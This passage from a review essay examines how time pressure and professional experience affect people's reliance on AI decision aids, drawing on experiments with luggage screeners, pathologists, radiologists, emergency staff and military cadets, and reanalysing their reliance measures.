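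Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of the aid's wrong or inferior recommendations that people ended up agreeing with. In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks throughout. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the clocks, then with them.

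| Experiment | Group | Over-reliance | Average score | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No aid | – | 0.58, 0.59 | 63, 41 |
| First | Advice first | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.74, 0.72 | 48, 39 |
| First | Judgement first | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.75 | 65, 56 |
| Second | No aid | – | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 |
| Second | Advice first | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 |
| Second | Judgement first | 0.36, 0.44 | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 |

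In the second experiment, over-reliance in the advice-first group rose from 0.41 to 0.59 under time pressure, but the average score fell by only 0.03. The aid gave poor advice on 40% of the aliens, so the rise of 0.18 means that people accepted about seven more poor recommendations per 100 aliens. If every one of these replaced a best answer, and half were inferior medicines that still earned half marks, the average score would fall by about 0.05. People without the aid lost 0.15 under time pressure, so the aid prevented most of the loss for hurried people who had it, even though they accepted more of its mistakes.

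The first experiment found no significant rise in over-reliance when the advice came first (0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them), which appears to conflict with the second experiment. With the clocks running, the advice-first groups behaved almost identically in both experiments, with over-reliance of 0.56 and 0.59 and times of 39 and 41 seconds per alien. The difference was in the results without the clocks, where people in the second experiment who never saw a clock spent 76 seconds on each alien, whereas those in the first spent only 48 seconds even in their unclocked shifts. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked one shift with the clocks kept working in much the same way after the clocks had gone, so the first experiment was comparing hurried people with people who had recently been hurried.

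Outside the laboratory, a guard who learns to clear alerts quickly during the morning rush may keep doing so at midday, when there is time to look at them properly. But the experiment lasted less than an hour, and nobody measured whether the habit persisted until the next day.

### Less time to look, or less time to weigh the advice

When the operator judges before seeing the aid's answer, a deadline can shorten either the time for looking at the object or the time for deciding what to do about the aid's answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these times separately in a spatial reasoning task and a task that involved estimating how many objects were in view.

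When people had less time to weigh the AI's suggestions, they followed them less and kept more often to their own first answers. This agrees with the anchoring account, in which a deadline cuts short the move from a first answer towards the advice. Shortening the initial look had different effects in the two tasks.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, published in October 2025, 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds before the pictures disappeared. They then had unlimited time to say whether the faces belonged to the same person and, after seeing the aid's answer, to change their own. The experimenters simulated the aid by reversing six of a real face-recognition system's 78 answers, which made it 92.3% accurate, and told participants this figure.

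When people had ten seconds to look at each pair, about 68% of their first answers were right, and they changed their answer on 14.8% of pairs. When they had two seconds, about 63% of first answers were right, and they changed their answer on 17.7%. With the aid, final accuracy was 79.8% after ten seconds and 77.6% after two, so the gap narrowed from about 5 percentage points to about 2.

Although hurried people switched more often, they did not accept significantly more of the aid's mistakes. This test was weak, because the aid made only two mistakes at each viewing time. When the aid was wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 31% of its initial level after a ten-second look and by 44% after a two-second look. That difference matches the researchers' prediction but could be chance.

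### Deadlines, bonuses and chatbots

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared a deadline with financial pressure. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. For each review, the workers gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The aid was a working text classifier, but Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that half of its answers were wrong, and did not tell the workers how accurate it was.

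Everyone could earn 50 cents for a correct answer. For some reviews, a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents. For others, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. The possible loss made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer on the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. With the deadline, people took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 seconds in the other conditions, and left a third of the allowed time unused on average. A visible clock can evidently make people rush more than the deadline requires.

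Haduong and Smith found that a deadline made people who began with the right answer hold out less often against wrong advice. It had no clear overall effect on how often people who began with the wrong answer switched to correct advice. Among participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, the deadline lowered both rates. These participants had become worse at telling good advice from bad, not more reliant on the aid, because greater reliance would have made them switch to correct advice more often.

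The same explanations had helped people use the advice well when there was no deadline, but the deadline removed that benefit. Someone with less time may read only the advice. Tatasciore and Loft tested a related remedy on people managing uninhabited vehicles in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*.

Some participants described a simpler change. One wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision", and said they had looked for typing errors and missing punctuation in the rest. The advice was right half of the time and people are right 55% of the time, so even total dependence on the aid would have lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how people used the advice than of how much harm the deadline did.

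In all of these studies, the aid gave its answer without being asked. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead let participants choose whether to consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as they solved seven short reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a confident explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

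The time-pressure experiment had 485 participants, of whom about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Those with the limit consulted the chatbot slightly less, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%. When they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, and its correct answers 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.3%. Some of them may have consulted the chatbot but run out of time before entering its answer. If so, these figures understate how willing hurried people were to follow it.

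The time limit reduced accuracy less among people who used the chatbot frequently. Among those who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% without a time limit to 34.0% with one. Frequent users' accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Their average drop was about 8.5 percentage points, roughly half that of the other group. The chatbot may explain only part of this difference, because participants chose whether to ask it, and those who asked often may have differed from the rest in other ways.

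In a further experiment without a deadline, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group with neither payment nor feedback. Haduong and Smith also paid for accuracy but gave no feedback, and the payments had little effect. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the difference between Shaw and Nave's groups, although the two studies' tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

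### The experiments side by side

| Study | Task | Deadline | Aid | Order | Effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Keller | Finding targets | Severe | Highly reliable | – | More following and better performance; in the follow-up, a gain only for targets that were hard to find |
| Rieger and Manzey, first experiment | Luggage X-rays | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Simulated, high or low reliability | Advice first | Worse performance with or without the aid |
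| Rieger and Manzey, second experiment | Luggage X-rays | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Simulated, high or low reliability | Judgement first | Worse performance only without the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues | Luggage X-rays | 5 or 10 seconds | Simulated, 85% right | Advice first | Worse performance; no more dependence on the aid |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Logic puzzles | 60 seconds, not enforced | Simulated, best answer 60% of the time | Either, in separate groups | No significant rise in over-reliance |
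| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Logic puzzles | 60 seconds, not enforced | Simulated, best answer 60% of the time | Either, in separate groups | Over-reliance up from 0.41 to 0.59 with advice first and from 0.36 to 0.44 with judgement first |
| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and counting | Separate limits for looking and for weighing advice | AI suggestions | Judgement first | Less following when people had less time to weigh the advice |
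| *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* | Matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | Simulated, 92.3% right | Judgement first | More switching to the aid's answer; no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Haduong and Smith | Spotting fake reviews | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | Working classifier, right on half of the chosen reviews | Judgement first | Less resistance to wrong advice |
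| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | 30 seconds or none | Working chatbot, instructed to be wrong on about half of the puzzles | Participants chose whether to ask | Slightly less use; no rise in following wrong answers |

### Why the results conflict

#### They measure different things

Several of these studies measure how often people end up agreeing with the aid, or how often they change their answer to match it. Both measures can rise under a deadline even if people are no more willing to defer to it.

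The face-matching study shows how. People can switch to the aid's answer only when they disagree with it, and hurried people disagree with a good aid more often because they make more mistakes of their own. If *p* is the person's accuracy before seeing the advice, *q* is the aid's accuracy, and their errors are independent, then for a yes-or-no question:

share of disagreements = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

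When *q* is 92.3%, a person who is right 68% of the time will disagree with the aid on about 35% of pairs, and one who is right 63% of the time will disagree on about 39%. Dividing the observed switches by these figures suggests that people switched to the aid's answer in about 42% of disagreements after a ten-second look and 45% after a two-second look. More than half of the extra switching after the shorter look would then come from the extra disagreements, and the rest from people being slightly more willing to switch when they disagreed. This estimate is rough because people and the aid may tend to make errors on the same faces.

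The over-reliance score in the alien puzzles has a similar weakness. A hurried person who would have chosen the inferior medicine anyway counts as over-relying if the aid recommends it. People without an aid scored much lower under time pressure, so some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.59 may be coincidence. Coincidence probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because it could also affect the judgement-first group, whose rate rose by only 0.08.

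Counting how often people use an aid can also be misleading. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, people matched missiles to missions with the option of automated help. They used the automation significantly more under time pressure, but did not significantly change how they approached the problem.

Accuracy, the measure in Rieger and Manzey's 2020 experiments, is an even less direct measure of reliance. If a deadline makes people search badly but also follow a good aid more, accuracy can stay the same. Researchers who report only accuracy could therefore miss a large shift in reliance. If they report only agreement with the aid, they could infer a shift when reliance has hardly changed.

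#### The aid has to become more useful than the operator

Hurried people have the most reason to follow an aid when the deadline greatly worsens their own performance and the aid is good. Task difficulty also matters, because people have more to gain from an aid when the task is hard. The 2013 follow-up to Rice and Keller supports this, as does an earlier attempt at the face-matching study that used easier faces. Its results leaned the same way as the later ones but were not statistically significant, probably because people did so well unaided that the advice could add little.

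The explanation also accounts for some of the differences between laboratories. In the second alien experiment, unaided people scored 0.66 without the clocks and 0.51 with them, while the aid stayed at 0.70. The aid's advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.19, and over-reliance rose sharply. In the 2021 luggage experiment, hurried people were right 83.7% of the time and the aid 85%, so they had little overall accuracy to gain by following it, and reliance did not change.

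Shaw and Nave's results fit less well. Without the chatbot, people were right 46.9% of the time with no time limit and 32.6% with a 30-second limit, while the chatbot was right about half of the time. By this logic, the deadline should have made people follow it more. Two features of the experiment may have prevented this. Consulting the chatbot took up some of the 30 seconds, whereas a red or green signal takes the operator almost no time to read. People also followed three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers even without a deadline, which left less room for an increase.

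The alien puzzles give a hint that reliance can reach a limit. Without the clocks, people who got advice first on only some of the aliens over-relied on it more than people who always got it, which Swaroop and colleagues call a scarcity effect. With the clocks, this effect disappeared. The clocks and the scarcity of advice each raised over-reliance on their own, but their effects did not add together.

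#### Order alone does not settle it

The anchoring account predicts that a deadline will make people follow advice more when it comes first and less when it comes after their own judgement. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment found a rise of 0.18 in one group and 0.08 in the other, which partly fits the prediction, but the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. Its standard error, calculated from those of the four averages, is about 0.09.

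Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments suggest the opposite. The hurried people who judged first were the ones who seemed to use the advice well.

Which stage the deadline shortens explains more of the pattern. In the face-matching study, and apparently in Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, people had less time to look but not less time to consider the advice. They had a weaker view of their own when they received the advice, and it influenced them at least as much as it influenced unhurried people. When Cao and colleagues cut the time for considering the advice, people followed it less. The time limits in the alien puzzles shortened both stages, so the effects may have partly cancelled, which would explain the small rise in the judgement-first group. However, a shorter look did not have the same effect in both of Cao and colleagues' tasks, so a weak first impression does not always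 lead people to follow the aid.

This would mean that a gate guard who glimpses an object for only two seconds, but then has time to think about the alert, may rely on the alert more than usual. A guard who has watched the visitor for a minute and formed a view, but has only two seconds to respond to the alert, may rely on it less. More reliance is not necessarily worse if the detector is good.

#### Some experiments could not have found much

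The experiments also differ in how well they could detect a change. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment shows that testing the same people with and without a deadline can hide an effect, because their haste carries over into the trials without one. Rieger and Manzey's 2020 experiments and the face-matching study both tested people this way, so they may also understate the effect of a deadline. The 2021 luggage experiment avoided this problem by using separate groups, but with only 45 people in total, it could have missed a moderate effect.

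Over-reliance is especially hard to measure when the aid is good, because people see so few of its errors. In the face-matching study, the aid gave only two wrong answers per viewing time, too few to tell much about any one person's reliance on it. Experimenters can get more wrong answers by making the aid worse, as Haduong and Smith did, but people may then treat it differently from one that is nearly always right.

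### Some people follow the aid more than others

People differ widely in how much they rely on an aid, which averages don't show. In both alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, "over-reliers" and "not-overreliers", by how often they agreed with the aid's poor advice. People tended to stay in the same group from the first half of the session to the second, with or without the clocks. In the second experiment, only the not-overreliers scored higher than both the people without an aid and the aid itself.

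Swaroop and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may be an underlying trait. Another explanation is skill. Someone who is good at the puzzles will notice more of the aid's mistakes, agree with fewer of them, score higher, and continue to do so in the second half. Everyone was new to the task, but beginners can still differ a great deal in how well they solve logic puzzles of this kind. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the same people's skill without the aid.

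Questionnaires have not reliably identified people who over-rely on an aid. Swaroop and colleagues asked people about five broad personality traits, how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and how well they thought they performed under time pressure. None of the answers significantly predicted over-reliance, though the measures were crude, with only a few questions per trait. Trust was a better predictor in Shaw and Nave's time-pressure experiment, where people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow it. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted neither, although in an earlier experiment without a deadline, people with higher scores were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

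Haduong and Smith found that people who reported more trust in the AI adviser seemed to follow its advice less. They were less likely to switch to the advice when it was correct and more likely to resist it when it was wrong. They answered the trust questions after the task, so their answers may reflect how the session went as much as any attitude they brought to it.

Stable differences of this sort could explain why one sample follows an aid more than another. They could also explain why a deadline increases reliance in one experiment and not in the next, but only if some kinds of people react to deadlines more strongly than others. Shaw and Nave found no sign of this. Trust, enjoyment of thinking and intelligence were related to people's use of the chatbot in much the same way with and without the time limit.

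One result from the first alien experiment leaves the possibility open. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three among people whose first shift had the clocks, but not among those who began without them. Perhaps the people who rely heavily on an aid when hurried are not the ones who do so when they have time. But the group that began without the clocks had only 41 participants, so its result is weak evidence that there is no link. If there is none, a supervisor who watches a new guard on a quiet afternoon will learn little about how far that guard will follow the detector during the morning rush.

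## Are experienced professionals less easily misled?

Most of the people in the deadline experiments were new to the task. Doctors who read tissue slides and scans have often practised for years, and some hospitals already give them AI aids. If experience protects people from an aid's mistakes, that protection should be visible among these doctors.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate by eye instead of counting, and they often disagree.

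Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with a working AI that showed its own percentage estimate and marked the cells it had detected. The AI was trained on one collection of breast-cancer images, while the test images came from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of the test images and made large errors on others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, although the experts could still enter an estimate after it ran out. The table shows how many percentage points their estimates were from the correct figure, on average.

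| | No deadline | Ten-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI improved accuracy overall. The deadline seemed to do less harm when the experts had the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. By this measure, switching did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Both results can be true because a large correction, such as from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40%, may not cross the threshold, while a small change, such as from 27% to 23%, can.

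The 38 overturned judgements are about 7% of the 560 made with the AI. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled people, because the advice was right in many of the 560. But some of the 38 may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence. An expert who says 27% today might say 23% in two weeks without any help, and nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without the AI.

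The September 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors with and without access to an AI's output. When doctors saw a wrong diagnosis from the AI, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and doctors never saw its output, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the symptoms themselves were misleading. The difference was not statistically significant.

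#### What the deadline did

The pathology experiment had 19 overturned judgements with the deadline and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the deadline and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. But the difference may be due to chance, because it has a standard error of about six points, reflecting the few cases and widely varying errors.

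The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice, with the same initial estimate (I), advice (A) and final estimate (F):

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

This measure of reliance equals the weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Unlike the weight of advice, it always stays between 0 and 1. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the deadline to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

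However, the formula ignores the direction of a change. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and ends at 10% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. Random changes between the two sessions therefore count as reliance, and a deadline probably makes estimates more random. A separate analysis that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the deadline, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The increase in reliance is probably real but small.

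#### Experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, about as much as the deadline raised it. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so the result mostly compares mid-career experts with those later in their careers.

Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. In this second result, the causation may run either way, because adopting the AI's figure may itself make someone more confident.

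Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors may also make too little use of accurate advice.

### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

An expert who disagrees with the AI has a reason to look again, but that warning is missing when both make the same mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Its experts and procedure match those of the 2026 paper, so the two papers are probably separate analyses of one experiment rather than independent evidence.

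The analysis covers cases in which both the expert's first estimate and the final one were wrong. When the AI erred in the same direction and was within 15 points of the expert, its figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the expert's first estimate. When the AI was further away, its weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's error was close to their own, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24 when it was not.

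The weights are rough because it is hard to tell which of two close numbers a person followed, and because the analysis leaves out experts who noticed a shared mistake and corrected it. The confidence scores are easier to interpret.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that the link between the AI's closeness to an expert's first estimate and the expert's acceptance of the AI's estimate was slightly weaker under a deadline, falling from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers had expected a deadline to make false confirmation worse. Hurried experts may have followed the AI more whether or not it agreed with them.

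### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests. The experimenters chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

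| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group of radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but still got over half of their ratings wrong.

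These figures don't show how much of the error the AI's suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with readings made without the AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to rate. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that results from a simulated system do not apply directly to practice.

A 2026 experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane found a smaller gap between beginners and veterans. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with advice from an AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had secretly altered the advice in 30% of cases, each time by one category. When the advice came first, the least experienced readers followed the altered suggestions 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Each experience level had only two readers, so one unusual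 reader could account for much of the difference.

A wrong suggestion is easy to believe when it is off by one category, but Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested much larger errors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an estimated cancer risk. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Among residents early in their training, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3% when the estimate was wrong. Among advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, it barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

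The advanced residents also recognised the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. A few years of training was enough protection in this experiment, although 15 years of practice was not in Dratsch's. The residents had an easier task, because the text described what the scan showed and they only had to know what the findings meant.

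### False alarms and silence

Experience seems to help more with false alarms than with misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The radiologists read each scan with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless.

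Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63.3% of their ratings that there was no aneurysm at the places where it raised false alarms. When they could see the false alarms, this fell to 23.3%. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without the AI. The most experienced readers also read faster with the AI (118 seconds per scan instead of 154), so they did not avoid its mistakes by taking longer.

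The beginners also gained more from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Junior staff may therefore benefit most from an aid even if it often misleads them.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found that experienced mammogram readers were much more easily misled when the AI flagged nothing. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

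The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did when it displayed scores of 10% and 35%. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

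When an alarm marks a harmless loop of blood vessel, an expert can look at the spot and recognise it as harmless, but without an alarm the expert has no particular place to check. Eye tracking showed that Taib's readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on mammograms with missed cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the fall in detection, so the readers may also have dismissed things they had looked at.

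In another experiment with working AI, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancers more accurately when they used the AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, where there could be a cancer the AI hadn't marked.

### Working aids in hospitals

Some trials find very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI. They lost accuracy after using it in 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% of observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting its errors. These low rates don't show that the pathologists were harder to mislead than Rosbach's experts, because an aid that is seldom wrong has few chances to mislead anyone.

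A less accurate aid can reduce professionals' accuracy more. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a January 2026 study, examined screening in which two readers review each case in turn. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, while the radiologists who read first averaged 84.5%. After a second radiologist's review, the final decision was right 80.8% of the time if the AI had read first and 85.0% if a person had. The second readers corrected many of the AI's errors, but the final decisions in those cases were still less accurate than the average radiologist working alone.

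Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its alerts in the first year and 12% by the second. They disagreed with only 2–3% of its negative results throughout. Their years of experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI. Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them.

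The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the system, or that they had started checking it less carefully. If 88% of alerts were correct, it would be ideal to reject only the other 12%, but if only 70% were correct, the first-year rate would have been closer to the right one. We can't tell which explanation is right from agreement rates unless we also know which patients had clots.

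### Ambulance crews and emergency calls

Ambulance crews may not have the extra minute that radiologists can usually take over a difficult scan. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency clinicians across the United States. The clinicians saw possible uses for AI in deciding which patients to treat first, coordinating teams and training, but worried that it would be unreliable, miss the context of the scene, add steps to their work and weaken their professional autonomy. Above all, they needed to keep a shared understanding of what was happening and what was likely to happen next.

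Hou and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of a cardiac emergency. Under high stress, paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Stress may therefore impair drilled routines less than the broader judgement needed to notice that an aid's assessment of a crisis is wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey from August 2026, emergency doctors who work remotely feared over-reliance on AI and loss of skill, but also delays from excessive or incorrect suggestions. Experts may also find an aid burdensome. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, published in February 2026, studied 12 specialists in childhood diabetes during a simulated emergency with a GPT-4 chatbot and concluded that AI was not ready to lead such cases.

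The best evidence of how emergency staff use a decision aid comes from a 2021 randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. A working model analysed 5,242 emergency calls and could alert dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model identified significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition. This looks like under-reliance on the model, though late alerts could have the same result.

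### Skill, confidence and knowledge of the aid

Professionals gain several things with experience, and none of these studies cleanly separates their effects, but skill at the task has the most support as an explanation. In an October 2025 study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a simulated aid influenced the most and least experienced doctors equally overall. But medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow the aid when it was wrong and to reject it when it was right, so the experienced doctors' advantage was in telling good advice from bad.

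*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study from May 2025, found a similar pattern. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points both among students and in the whole group. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 points overall.

Senior professionals are not always harder to mislead. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a July 2025 study of hospital-admission predictions, found that clinicians with more years of experience agreed with the AI more often. But the study had only ten clinicians, and the cases the AI got wrong seemed to be harder, so even a skilled clinician might have had little reason to disagree with it.

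Confidence may keep a doctor from adopting wrong advice, but it can also keep them from adopting correct advice. If an AI confirms a doctor's mistaken judgement, the doctor's confidence rises when it should fall. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a June 2026 study of residents reading mammograms, found that some became more or less confident without changing their rating. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

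Knowing how the aid fails could help where skill helps least, because a reader who knows which cancers the software tends to miss can search for them even when it flags nothing. There is little direct evidence that doctors learn this by using the aid. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, from July 2026, reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Many readers in Kim's study assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about misses. Such a belief can be slow to correct. Taib and colleagues used up to three years of follow-up to establish which mammograms were healthy, and a radiologist in an ordinary clinic may wait as long to learn that a reassuring result was wrong.

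## What changes when the decision is whether to use force?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reassuring result can order another scan, but a gunner who shoots someone because of a wrong label can't undo the shot, and one who waits too long may lose a colleague. These stakes could make people examine the evidence more closely and rely less on the aid. They could also make people glad to let the aid decide, because sharing the blame makes a death easier to live with. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss this way of avoiding guilt as "moral buffering".

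Experiments on decisions to use force have used pretend weapons and mostly scripted decision aids. People followed worthless advice more than half the time in some experiments, while advice made no detectable difference in others.

### Four seconds to approve a drone strike

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. Each scenario described a target and the risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure, and the participant had to attack or hold fire. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and some clearly ruled it out. In the rest, which the researchers call moral trials, an attack would kill enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

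Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. They worked with and without an AI, whose recommendation appeared after they had read the scenario but before they decided. The paper does not report how often the recommendations were right.

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 1.8% of those that clearly did not, and 60.3% of the moral trials. The paper reports no significant effect of the deadline or the AI on these percentages. But the overall percentage of attacks is a poor measure of reliance on the AI, because opposite effects can cancel out. If the AI had recommended attacking in half of the moral trials and holding fire in the other half, and each recommendation had shifted decisions by 20 percentage points, participants would have attacked in about 80% of the trials where it recommended attacking and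 40% of the others. The average would still be about 60%. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a related experiment with cadets in which the AI's behaviour did affect moral decisions.

The later preprint *Split-Second Decisions* provides a better test, because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers made wrong or morally questionable choices more often when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not strengthen this effect or significantly change their moral decisions in general. The researchers conclude that time pressure affects moral decisions less than they had expected.

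That may be true, but obvious errors are also quick to catch. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft on managing uninhabited vehicles that had a different result. People caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. A deadline may do more harm when errors take work to find.

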